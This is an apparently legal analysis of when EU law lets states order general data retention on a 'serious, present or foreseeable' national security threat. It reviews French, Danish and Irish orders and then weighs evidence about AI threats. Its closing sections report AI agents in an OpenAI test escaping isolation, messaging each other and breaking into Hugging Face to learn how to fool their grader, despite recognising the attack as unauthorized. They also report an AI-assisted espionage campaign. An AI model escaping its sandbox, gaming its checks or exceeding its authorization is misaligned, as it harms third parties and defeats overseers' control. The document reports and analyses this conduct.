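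The Court probably wrote of a "terrorist threat" here because the directive allows authorities to use passenger data only against terrorist offences and serious crime, so other threats to national security were outside the case. An opponent of an AI certification might still argue from this wording that the Court had terrorism in mind all along. A government could make more use of the fact that the Court kept the word "foreseeable" when it applied the formula to another measure that affects people whom nobody suspects.

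### Huawei masts and Lithuanian contracts

Two Advocates General applied a similar test to other security measures in 2026. In *Elisa Eesti*, an Estonian telephone company applied in 2022 to use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its mobile networks. The authorities classified Huawei as high-risk and allowed the equipment only for a limited time. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta accepted on 19 March that states may exclude such equipment to protect national security, but not on a "general suspicion". In her view, they must assess the intended use of the equipment and the risks that come with it.

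COBALT's *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security*, a law firm's summary of the Opinion, notes that Ćapeta referred to the data retention judgments and explained that the same principles apply to restrictions on technology. In each case the state must identify a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat.

Her method is useful for AI. As the law firm Covington describes it, the authorities must ask whether the risks associated with a foreign state extend to the manufacturer, and whether the manufacturer's risks extend to the particular hardware and software. Geopolitical concerns alone are not enough. An official concerned about AI could similarly start with the general risk of advanced systems, connect it to a named system, and then identify the people or networks through which that system could harm the country. If the official cannot connect the general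 risk to a named system, the certification probably rests on a general suspicion.

Ćapeta did not expect judges to repeat the technical analysis. In MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism*, Elif Biber explains that the authorities must give reasonable explanations for finding a genuine risk, and that national courts can use special techniques to examine sensitive information. The authorities may also rely on assessments by EU bodies, even non-binding ones. This would let a government cite EU documents on AI. However, the EU documents on mobile networks identified Huawei and similar suppliers as presenting materially higher risks, whereas a document that describes loss of control as a possible property of advanced models does not identify a dangerous system in the same way.

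Autovici concerns a Lithuanian law, adopted after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that lets the authorities exclude companies from public contracts. They excluded one company from a passenger car contract and another from a railway equipment contract because of alleged links with foreign actors. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises Andrea Biondi's Opinion of 8 September in *Advocate General Biondi* (2026). He called for an individual assessment based on evidence that is relevant to the contract and recent enough to reflect the current threat. He also said the reviewing court must have full access to the evidence, including confidential material. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, he requires the threat to be real, present and sufficiently serious.

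The demand for recent evidence would matter a good deal in an AI case, because developers replace their models every few months. A test of a withdrawn model is poor evidence of a current threat, unless copies are still in circulation. Old evidence can also understate the danger, if the government's opponents rely on the failures of a model when later ones are more capable.

Neither Opinion binds the Court, and the summary on Mondaq, written after Biondi's Opinion, described both judgments as upcoming. Both formulas omit the word "foreseeable", and an opponent could build an argument on this. Removing a company's equipment is a much smaller intrusion than recording a whole population's communications, so it would be strange if the population had the weaker protection.

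There are reasons not to read too much into the absence of "foreseeable" from the Opinions. Their wording comes from older cases on free movement, where states had to show that a person's conduct presented a current danger, and neither Advocate General was interpreting the retention test. In 2022 the Court confirmed that a foreseeable threat can justify retention. The two wordings also differ less than they appear to, because a threat can be present while its harm lies in the future. Ćapeta required an assessment of the risk that Huawei's equipment posed, but did not require Estonia to wait until someone had used it for spying. The Opinions therefore support a strict approach to evidence more than they support removing "foreseeable" from the test.

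### Whether precaution lowers the standard

Under the EU's precautionary principle, authorities may act against a possible danger to health or the environment before scientists have established how large it is. The leading case is Pfizer Animal Health v Council (2002), decided by the Court of First Instance (now the General Court). Farmers gave animals low doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. The Council of the European Union withdrew the drug's authorisation because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related medicines less effective. The court upheld the ban even though the EU's scientific committee had not found an immediate risk to public health.

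It held that authorities need not wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. They may consider how severe and how reversible the harm would be. They may also depart from the advice of their own scientific committee if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. But they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on mere conjecture. The data available at the time must provide adequate evidence of the risk.

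A government worried about AI would find most of this attractive, because the experts disagree, the evidence is incomplete and the harm might be irreversible. It could also argue that precaution has already justified limits on fundamental rights, since the ban on Pfizer's product restricted the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU Charter also protects.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. In Pfizer the burden fell on the company that sold the suspected product and on its customers, whereas a retention order would burden millions of people who have nothing to do with the danger. The precautionary principle also allows the authorities to act although the science is uncertain, but the retention case law permits exceptions to confidentiality only so far as is strictly necessary, so uncertainty about the threat counts against the state. The Court did not use the precautionary principle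 to set the standard of proof in La Quadrature du Net or in the Irish case.

A rule that stopped a developer from releasing a model until it had passed further tests would be closer to the virginiamycin ban than general data retention is. If precaution justifies such a rule, the case for recording everyone's communications becomes weaker, because the state has a more direct way to reduce the risk. Pfizer is more useful for setting a minimum standard of evidence, since evidence too speculative to justify banning a feed additive could hardly justify general retention.

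### How near a foreseeable threat must be

The Court has not defined "foreseeable" in months or years, but the purpose of a retention order suggests a limit. Suppose providers must keep each record for twelve months and then delete it. If a catastrophe is ten years away and nobody has begun to prepare it, every record made this year will have been deleted long before it could help.

The catastrophe itself may be more than a year away, but conduct that the records could help to uncover must be foreseeable during the order. A group might need three years to produce a pathogen, but buy equipment and recruit a biologist in the first few months. For loss of control, the conduct might be the theft of a model, or an escaped system's use of paid helpers. An estimate that AI systems could escape human control by 2035 gives a judge no reason to expect any such conduct in the next twelve months.

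The kind of evidence required is harder to settle than the timing. "Foreseeable" could require a known plot, a known capability and actors likely to use it, or only a credible expert forecast.

### A known plot

On the strictest reading, the authorities must know of a particular plan. For example, they might have intercepted a message about using an AI system to prepare an attack on the water supply. This reading fits the requirement that concrete circumstances have arisen and would keep the exception narrow. A judge could check the evidence fairly easily, and the order would naturally end once the police had stopped the plot.

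If the law required a known plot, "foreseeable" would add almost nothing to "present", because a plot already under way is a present threat. The requirement would also leave little room for general retention. If the police know who the plotters are, they can use targeted retention or a quick freeze, so general retention would fail the strict necessity test. It would be available mainly when the authorities know that somebody is planning an attack but not who. The Court's wording does not suggest so small an exception, since the Court required individual suspicion only for real-time collection.

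The risk of AI helping someone develop weapons would meet the test only if the authorities had discovered an actual plan. Loss of control may involve no plotters, so the nearest equivalent to a discovered plan is a system that is already breaking into networks without anyone's instructions, which would be a present threat.

### A known capability and likely actors

On an intermediate reading, the state must identify an existing capability and actors likely to use it, but need not know of a plan. For example, it might show that a particular model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, that an extremist group has tried to obtain such a weapon, and that the group can access the model.

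This gives "foreseeable" a separate meaning while still requiring concrete circumstances, since the model, its test results and the group's earlier attempts are all existing facts. It resembles Ćapeta's step-by-step assessment of Huawei equipment. It also explains why a state might need general retention, because the state can know that likely attackers exist without knowing their names or where they live.

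This reading could justify retaining data indefinitely, because both parts of the threat can become permanent. There will probably always be somebody who wants a biological weapon, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A judge should therefore require evidence that particular groups, or at least a recognisable type of group, want the capability and have some of the money, training or materials to use it. The state should also be able to say what has changed recently. Even so, a government could have trouble renewing an order based on a downloadable model if nothing new had happened since the first order.

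Loss of control over an AI system can also fit this reading, though less easily. The system would be both the source of the capability and the actor, and its observed behaviour would take the place of a group's intentions. The state would have to show that the system can break into computers or copy itself, that it has done such things without instruction, and that it has access to networks from which it could do serious harm. Laboratory test results would be weaker evidence than incidents on real networks, because a developer who can still switch the system off may prevent the harm. Requiring proof that the system "wants" anything would be too strict, and repeated conduct is more useful evidence of what it will do next.

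### A credible expert forecast

On the broadest reading, it is enough that qualified people expect the threat to arise. This is close to the everyday meaning of "foreseeable", which is the minimum the Court set. Ćapeta accepted that authorities may draw on expert assessments, and Pfizer allows action before the science is complete. There is also a strong practical argument for this reading, since a state that waited for the first AI catastrophe as proof of the threat might then be unable to act on it.

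The Court requires circumstances that "have arisen", but a forecast is an opinion about what may happen. Publishing that opinion is hardly the kind of circumstance the Court meant. Because experts disagree, a government could almost always find some who expected a disaster, and their forecast would usually apply to every country and have no end date. When the French Conseil d'État reviewed a terrorist threat in 2021, it relied on a list of facts.

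The usefulness of expert opinion depends largely on how the experts reached their conclusion. If specialists examined a stolen AI model and concluded that a named group could use it within months, their opinion would help a judge understand concrete evidence. An average of many experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe this century would not, even if every expert had answered carefully. Similarly, a town might evacuate because a meteorologist used today's pressure and wind measurements to predict a storm for Thursday, but not because a climate scientist, who may be just as competent, expects more severe storms this century.

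### Which AI scenarios would pass

The table shows how the three readings apply to six scenarios, on the assumption that each threat is grave enough to concern national security, that it could affect the state issuing the order, and that credible experts expect serious harm. No court has decided a case of this kind.

| Scenario | Known plot | Known capability and likely actors | Expert forecast |
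|---|---|---|---|
| A group is using AI to prepare a biological attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model gives substantial help with such an attack, and groups with some means have sought the weapon, but the authorities know of no plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same model is available, but there is no evidence about who might use it | No | No | Yes |
| An AI system is attacking networks and its developer cannot stop it | Yes, if its attacks can take the place of a plot | Yes | Yes |
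| A system has repeatedly escaped its restrictions in tests, but its developer can still switch it off | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Experts expect that some future system will escape human control | No | No | Yes |

The middle column fits the judgments best. Requiring a plot would make the word "foreseeable" almost unnecessary, while accepting a forecast alone would remove the difference between concrete circumstances and a permanent risk. A government should therefore base its certification on evidence of a capability and the actors likely to use it, and cite forecasts to help interpret that evidence.

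The fifth scenario is the most difficult. One can argue that the threat is real and near enough because the escapes are concrete circumstances and the developer's control might fail without warning. The argument against is that the threat depends on a further failure that has not occurred, and that the state can order the developer to improve its safeguards or shut the system down. This second argument is stronger while the system runs only on the developer's own computers. It would be much weaker if copies had reached other people's machines, or if the developer did not know how many copies there were.

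## What evidence states have used to certify threats so far

France, Denmark and Ireland have all ordered general and indiscriminate retention on national security grounds since the Court of Justice set its conditions in 2020. France is the most useful example of how much proof courts have accepted as enough, because campaigners and telecom companies have challenged its rules twice, and each time the Conseil d'État published the facts it thought proved the threat.

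### The French ruling of April 2021

French regulations required telephone companies, internet access providers and hosting services to keep records of all their users for a year. Several associations, including French Data Network and La Quadrature du Net, and the telecom companies Free and Free Mobile asked the Conseil d'État to strike down the rules. The Conseil d'État referred questions to the EU Court of Justice in 2018 and applied the answers on 21 April 2021.

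The government had never certified a threat, since the old rules did not require it to. The judges in the Conseil d'État's *French Data Network et autres* (2021) therefore made the finding themselves, after one of the court's chambers had gathered evidence. They concluded that France faced a serious and genuine threat that was present as well as foreseeable. Paragraph 44 lists their reasons:

- Six terrorist attacks in France in 2020 had killed seven people and injured eleven.
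- The authorities had already foiled two more attacks in 2021.
- Vigipirate, the government's terrorism alert system, had stood at its highest level from 29 October 2020 to 4 March 2021, and at the next level down since then.
- France's armed forces, technology and economy made it a target for foreign spies. Companies large and small had suffered industrial espionage, sabotage, attacks on their reputation and the poaching of experts.
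- Radical and extremist groups had become more active, which seriously threatened public peace.

Some of these items are much stronger evidence than others. The attacks are on the public record, so anyone can check them. An alert level is weaker evidence, because the government that wants the records also sets the level. It is hard to see how the poaching of experts could seriously destabilise the country, and threats to public peace sound more like a matter of public security than national security.

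The judges quoted the Court of Justice's definition of national security, but they assessed the threat against a French list, the "fundamental interests of the Nation" in Article L. 811-3 of the internal security code. This broad list includes the prevention of organised crime, which the Court of Justice ranks below national security, and the country's major economic, industrial and scientific interests. It also includes preventing the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, which a French official could cite when certifying a threat of AI-assisted weapons. A court that kept strictly to the EU definition would give less weight to that category and ask how much damage the weapons could do.

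The only fault the Conseil d'État found with retention for national security was that French law did not require the government to check regularly whether the threat still existed. The judges gave the government six months to introduce such a check, at least once a year, and told companies to keep retaining the records in the meantime. This is in tension with the Court of Justice's refusal to let national courts keep unlawful general retention in force for a transitional period. The French judges answered, in effect, that they had just established the threat themselves, so only the missing review was unlawful.

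### The yearly decrees

The French Parliament rewrote Article L. 34-1 of the postal and electronic communications code in July 2021. Under paragraph III, the Prime Minister may issue a retention order by decree when there is a "serious, present or foreseeable" threat to national security. The Court of Justice also requires the threat to be "genuine", a word the article omits. The omission probably matters little in court, because French judges must apply the EU test, but an official who copied only the statute's wording would miss part of what the state has to prove.

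Under the article, an order can last at most a year, though the Prime Minister may renew it if the conditions still hold. Companies must keep each record for a year, even if the order ends before then. A record made on the last day of a year-long order therefore stays in storage until almost two years after the order began.

Prime Minister Jean Castex signed the first order on 20 October 2021, one day short of six months after the ruling. In the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021), the certification is a single line in the preamble that refers to "the serious and present threat to national security". Castex named no attack, group or intelligence assessment. He also cited urgency, and the order took effect immediately on publication.

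A year later, his successor, Élisabeth Borne, used the same line about the threat in the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022* (2022). She dropped the reference to urgency and set the order to take effect on 21 October 2022.

French prime ministers have renewed the general retention order every year since 2021, according to *Les opérateurs vont continuer de conserver les données de connexion des Français* (2025), a report by the technology site CommentCaMarche. Sébastien Lecornu signed the fifth decree, Decree 2025-980, which took effect on 21 October 2025. It covers telephone and internet companies as well as platforms such as Facebook, X and Instagram, which must keep the identifiers of what users post and the time and nature of each action. Because the statute limits each order to one year, France needed a sixth decree to continue general retention after October 2026.

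A French certification can be extremely short. If a prime minister issued a decree citing "the serious and present threat from artificial intelligence", it would have the same form as the decrees of 2021 and 2022. The evidence would become public only if somebody sued.

### The decision of 30 June 2023

Free, Free Mobile and two individuals sued over the 2022 decree. The Conseil d'État (2023) dismissed their claims in decision no. 468361, and paragraph 9 contains an updated account of the threat. The table shows it beside the 2021 account.

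| Kind of evidence | Ruling of April 2021 | Decision of June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed terrorist attacks | Six in 2020, with seven dead and eleven injured | Eight since 2020 |
| Foiled terrorist attacks | Two in early 2021 | Ten, including four in 2021 and three in 2022 |
| Possible attackers | Radical and extremist groups | Sunni Islamists; attackers sent from Syria and Iraq; the many people convicted of terrorism or detained for it; radicalised ordinary offenders; far-right and far-left groups |
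| Foreign states | Espionage and interference, including theft of companies' know-how | Espionage and interference, particularly in the context of the war in Ukraine |
| Cyberattacks | Not mentioned | Recent foiled attempts on financial and industrial systems, notably those of operators of vital importance |
| Official alert level | Two levels of Vigipirate | Not mentioned |

Operators of vital importance are the companies and public bodies that run essential services, such as power and water. The judges also mentioned instability in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, and observed that terrorists in France increasingly choose their own ideas and plan their own attacks. That last point supports the case for general retention, since the police are less likely to know of a person in advance if he takes no instructions from an organisation abroad.

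The companies and individuals argued that the Prime Minister had given too few reasons for the order. They relied on the principle, also found in Article 41 of the EU Charter, that authorities must explain their decisions. The Conseil d'État replied that, for a general measure of this kind, she only had to find that a serious and present threat justified the order. She did not have to set out the facts behind that finding.

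This is more persuasive for terrorism than it would be for AI. In 2022 any French reader could guess which attacks the Prime Minister had in mind. A reader told only that France faced a threat from AI would not know whether she meant a stolen model, a group with a laboratory or a system nobody could switch off. That reader could not sensibly decide whether to challenge the order. A court could therefore require more explanation for AI even if it accepted one line about terrorism.

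The Conseil d'État applied what French lawyers call normal review to the existence of the threat, which means the judges decided for themselves whether the government had assessed the facts correctly. Under the weaker form of review, they would have intervened only if the government had made an obvious mistake. A technical subject or a government claim of special expertise would therefore not be enough to exempt an AI certification from examination in France.

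It is harder to tell how thorough this review is in practice, because the published assessment is only one paragraph long. The judges did not name the eight attacks, describe any of the foiled ones or explain how they had checked the numbers. They described many of the threats, but not all, as particularly serious, and concluded that together the threats could justify general retention. They did not rank the threats or say whether any one would have been enough. Outsiders have few ways to contest a count of foiled plots, because the details are usually secret.

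The timing also limits what a challenge can achieve. The decision came more than eight months after the order took effect, when the order had less than four months left to run. The Conseil d'État pointed out that opponents can ask an urgent applications judge to suspend a decree in the meantime. That would help against a certification with an obvious defect, but the judge would have difficulty with a dispute about what an AI model can do.

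The challengers also argued that a government should have to identify a different threat each time it issues a new order. The judges held that neither EU law nor the French code requires the new threat to differ from the old one in kind or intensity. The government only has to show that a serious threat exists when it renews the order.

That holding fits the Court of Justice's wording, because a state may renew an order if the threat "persists", which means the same threat can justify renewal. However, the evidence in the French case had changed by 2023, when the file included attacks and foiled plots from 2021 and 2022, the war in Ukraine and a list of attempted cyberattacks. The decision therefore supports renewing an order for an old threat on new evidence. It gives much less support to a government that resubmits the previous year's evidence, which might happen with AI if the original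 certification concerned one model and nobody had misused it since.

### Whether the exception has become permanent

Critics say that France has turned a temporary exception into an ordinary rule. CommentCaMarche reports their complaints that France gets around the Court of Justice's case law by renewing the decree every year, and that the decree is vague about the threat and the safeguards. They also fear that the state will gradually use the records for less serious purposes.

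These critics' best evidence is a July 2022 ruling by the French Court of Cassation, the country's highest court for criminal cases. The court considered whether prosecutors could use telephone records that companies had kept under the old rules. It held that terrorism and the activity of radical groups had exposed France to a serious and genuine threat since December 1994, when Algerian militants hijacked an Air France airliner. On that view, the exceptional situation had already lasted more than 27 years.

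In 2023 the Conseil d'État answered the complaint that general retention was permanent by citing its procedural safeguards. Each order lasts at most a year, the government can end it early and may renew it only if the conditions still hold, and anyone affected can go to court. With those safeguards, the judges held, general retention did not interfere disproportionately with private life.

The Court of Justice put no limit on the number of renewals, so yearly renewal is legally defensible, and critics go too far if they mean that it is unlawful in itself. But the Court also required that retention not become systematic, and a procedure that produces the same result every year does not show that anyone is seriously considering the alternative. Five consecutive decrees are equally consistent with a persistent threat and with a government that renews out of habit.

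Another reason to expect renewal, largely unrelated to national security, is that the French police depend on the same records to solve crimes. In 2021 the Conseil d'État accepted that the records were decisive for many criminal investigations and that companies rarely keep data on incoming calls or locations unless required to. It considered targeted retention unworkable, for much the same practical reasons that member states later gave in the Council. The Conseil d'État's *Connection data* (2021), an English press release on the ruling, describes its solution, a quick freeze of data retained for national security so that it can be used in criminal investigations. Mildebrath and González Vidal consider this contrary to the Court of Justice's rule on later use.

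The French state has a strong motive to keep finding a threat. The Conseil d'État said that EU law left the French constitution's guarantees of public safety intact "as long as" a serious threat justified general retention. If the threat ended, the police would lose most of the records, and the court would have to face the conflict between EU law and the constitution that it had avoided.

A sceptical judge might suspect the same motive behind an AI certification, for example if the terrorist threat in a country faded and the government declared AI a serious threat to national security in the month its retention order was due to expire. The new threat might be real, but the judge would have good reason to look closely at the evidence, because the police would want the records either way.

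### Orders in Denmark and Ireland

Since March 2022, Denmark's Administration of Justice Act has let the Minister of Justice order general retention for up to a year at a time. The legal test follows the Court of Justice's wording more closely than the French code does, and it requires sufficiently concrete circumstances. The minister made the first order that same month, and later orders have extended retention from year to year.

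The main public evidence in Denmark is the terrorist threat assessment by the Centre for Terror Analysis, part of the Danish Security and Intelligence Service. The centre describes where the threat comes from and rates it on a five-level scale, which it put at level four in 2022. Danish readers can examine much of the case for an order without suing, which is an advantage over the French system. However, the level is only a conclusion. If it stays at four for many years, it begins to look like the general and permanent risk that the Court of Justice said was not enough, and the minister has to rely on the more specific facts in the assessment.

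In Ireland, a judge makes the retention order under the Communications (Retention of Data) (Amendment) Act 2022, which parliament passed after the Court of Justice's ruling in the Irish murder case. The Minister for Justice assesses the threat to the security of the state and applies to a designated High Court judge, who hears the application in private with nobody appearing to oppose it. The High Court made its first order in June 2023.

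The Irish procedure has the better timing, because a judge examines the evidence before companies have to keep anything. But outsiders learn the least from it, since they find out that the judge accepted the minister's case but not what the case was. This would be a serious disadvantage for AI, because a judge assessing a claim about an AI model would lack the long experience of credible threats that judges can draw on in terrorism cases. The judge would also hear no opposing expert who could explain, for example, that a test had measured only how well the model answers written questions.

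### What the accepted evidence has in common

The most detailed public evidence comes from France and mostly concerns past events. The judges counted completed and foiled attacks, but did not estimate the probability of another attack or cite a forecast. They had little need to, because eight completed attacks in under three years made another foreseeable. There is no comparable series of AI catastrophes, so a government would need other evidence to prove that one is foreseeable.

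The attacks that the French judges cited for 2020 killed seven people, which is little harm compared with what people usually mean by an AI catastrophe. The court evidently did not think that a threat to national security requires mass casualties. The attacks were presumably serious because they were part of a campaign against French society by people who meant to continue it. A government with evidence of a hostile group using AI could make the same argument from a few small attacks. This argument would be harder to make from a few unconnected accidents with AI systems.

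Most of the evidence also concerns human attackers, though the judges usually described types of people, such as Islamists, returning fighters, radicalised prisoners, extremists and foreign spies, rather than naming individuals. This helps a certification about weapons uplift, because it suggests the state can describe the likely users of a dangerous model in general terms. The evidence offers little for loss of control, since no court in these cases had to consider a threat without people behind it.

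The item on cyberattacks is the closest to AI. The Conseil d'État cited only attempts that the authorities had foiled, did not say who was responsible, and mentioned no successful attack on a vital operator. A government could reasonably use this to argue that it need not wait for a disaster. If engineers had stopped an AI system while it was breaking into a power company's network, the government could cite this in its certification as a similar past event, even if investigators had not established whether a person had instructed the system to do it.

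This argument has an important limit, because the cyberattacks came last in a long list, after terrorism, espionage and extremism, and the judges assessed the list as a whole. Nobody knows whether the foiled cyberattacks, the spying or the extremist groups would each have justified general retention on their own. Terrorism comes first in both French accounts and is supported by the most facts. The two courts that gave reasons, the Conseil d'État and the Court of Cassation, never had to consider a threat that didn't include terrorism.

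Official assessments have helped to establish a threat, but alongside other evidence. In 2021, the Conseil d'État cited the Vigipirate level as confirmation of a threat already evident from the attacks. It did not mention the level in 2023. The Danish assessment gives a threat level and describes groups and methods. By this standard, an intelligence service's statement that AI is dangerous would strengthen a case based on documented incidents, but would be weak evidence without them.

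### Whether a certification has mentioned AI

The French decrees of 2021 and 2022 do not mention AI, and neither did the judges when they described the threat in 2021 and 2023. The Danish assessment concerns terrorism, so AI could appear in it only as a tool terrorists might use.

French ministers have since begun to connect AI with national security in other settings. On 19 November 2026, Lecornu presented a cybersecurity plan after a year of serious attacks, including a large theft of data from the tax authority and an attack on refrigeration plants that the French services attribute to Iran. Clubic's *Après le piratage du fisc et des frigos* (2026) reports his view that criminals, hostile states and publicity-seeking activists all threaten the country, and that AI multiplies what they can do. He added that scenarios he had once imagined were now "practical cases".

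The plan is not a certification, and its measures are quite different from data retention. Every ministry must spend at least 5 per cent of its digital budget on cybersecurity from 2027 and 10 per cent from 2030, officials are to cut unnecessary connections between government systems, and a bill would place stricter duties on nearly 20,000 organisations. But the attacks are the sort of evidence that French judges have accepted before. They have happened and affected important systems, and in one case the authorities have named a foreign state.

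A government could easily add a sentence about AI to this material the next time it had to defend a decree. It would then be certifying a threat from criminals and foreign states who use AI, and a court would very likely uphold the decree because of the evidence of terrorism and espionage elsewhere in the file. The judgment would therefore not settle whether AI could justify general retention on its own. That question would be answered only if a government certified an AI threat without relying on terrorism, or if a court rejected the rest of the evidence.

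## What the evidence on AI shows, item by item

A government that certified an AI threat without relying on terrorism would need evidence of that threat. It could submit experiments, company reports, investigations of incidents, forecasts and official statements, but these prove different things. A test can show a capability, meaning something an AI system can do or help someone do. Police or intelligence work can identify an actor likely to use it. An incident report describes a past event, and a forecast shows only what its author expects. If "foreseeable" requires a known capability and likely actors, as the judgments suggest, one kind of document will probably not be enough.

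### A laboratory trial with novices

The most informative public experiment on AI and biological weapons took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 volunteers to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

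The volunteers worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy research. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent of that group), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). This gives no sign that AI helped much, though a gap of one person is too small to show that it made people less successful.

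Other results were somewhat better for AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and more of the group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

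The small number of successes also limits what the main result can prove. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The trial therefore does not establish whether AI gives novices the ability to make biological weapons. The burden of proof is on the state, so a government's opponents do not need to prove that AI gives no such ability.

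The trial may also overstate or understate the danger. The volunteers did not have to buy equipment or set up a laboratory, and some of the tasks were simpler than the real work, so success would not have meant they could make a weapon. But a hostile group might include a trained biologist who could spot the models' mistakes, which were frequent when the volunteers had to choose DNA fragments. Companies have also replaced the models since 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

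Judges have good reason to be careful with written tests. Language models had already outperformed experts on questions about laboratory work, yet both groups of volunteers rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If an official cites a model's high score on a virology exam, the judge should ask whether anyone has used that model to do laboratory work.

### Precautionary ratings and positive findings

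AI developers publish their own ratings of how dangerous their models could be. Some ratings mean that the company has found a dangerous capability, while others mean only that it has been unable to rule one out. An official who treats the second kind as the first will overstate the evidence.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI made a similar decision about one of its products two months later. This caution is sensible for a company, which can protect a model first and study it afterwards. But the state has to show that a threat is genuine, which is almost the reverse of being unable to rule one out.

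OpenAI's assessment of a model called Astra began as a precaution and became a finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level at which its safety policy requires especially strong protection. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, the first model it had placed there.

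A model is Critical under this policy if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer running it. It also found several flaws in an operating system and combined them to gain full control.

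This is strong evidence of a capability, and much stronger than anything in the biological trial. A judge would still have reservations, because OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the assessment and announced the result. The company also had a commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful. But the finding obliged it to delay parts of the release and restrict access, so it is less likely to have made the claim lightly.

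The larger gap is that the rating does not identify an attacker. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. In its tests, the model refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has other filters behind these refusals. A government would have to show that some hostile group could get past all of these protections or had obtained a similar model elsewhere.

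The rating would be more relevant to a particular state if its national cyber agency confirmed that the flaws affected software in the country's hospitals and ministries. A judge could then see how the danger would reach that country. But the agency would normally fix the flaws at the same time, which would reduce the threat.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company believed with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for only a few decisions in each attack.

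Of the items on weapons uplift, this campaign comes closest to evidence that a court has already accepted. The French judges had counted foreign espionage and foiled cyberattacks among the threats to France. The official could point to both here, as well as to a hostile state's involvement and an AI system that carried out most of the operation. The campaign also shows that an attacker can get past a developer's safeguards, which a rating such as Astra's cannot show.

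Almost everything known about this case comes from Anthropic, which weakens it as evidence. The company did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that outside experts would need to check its account, and some security researchers complained about this at the time. It also reported that Claude's output sometimes included invented results, such as claims to have obtained passwords that did not work. A government whose ministry was among the targets could supply evidence from its own investigators. Without such evidence, a judge in Portugal or Austria could learn little from the case about the threat to their own country.

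The harm was also espionage, which states have suffered for centuries without being destabilised. To use this case as evidence of a coming catastrophe, the government would have to explain why AI changes the scale, perhaps by letting one group attack hundreds of essential services at once. The case does not establish that, because it involved only thirty targets and a few successes.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

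In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. Nobody had told the agents to do this. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or visiting websites.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 extremely hard tasks, and some may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and from 10 July they turned to Hugging Face.

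METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, worked with Redwood Research on its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They already had a way of producing the answers to their tasks, but wrongly believed that the automatic marking system would reject answers they had not earned. They attacked mainly to learn how that system worked so that they could fool it.

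The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords and access keys. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and informed the police. OpenAI later added that the agents had run programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and taken full control of one. They had also broken into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and into part of OpenAI's own research network.

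### Whether people had lost control

The agents clearly acted outside human direction. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the group continued.

It is harder to judge whether people could reliably have stopped the agents, because for much of the time nobody was trying to. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what the agents were doing. They removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected system, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company failed to act on.

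Even after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI did not realise that it was responsible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the staff connected them to the break-in the next day.

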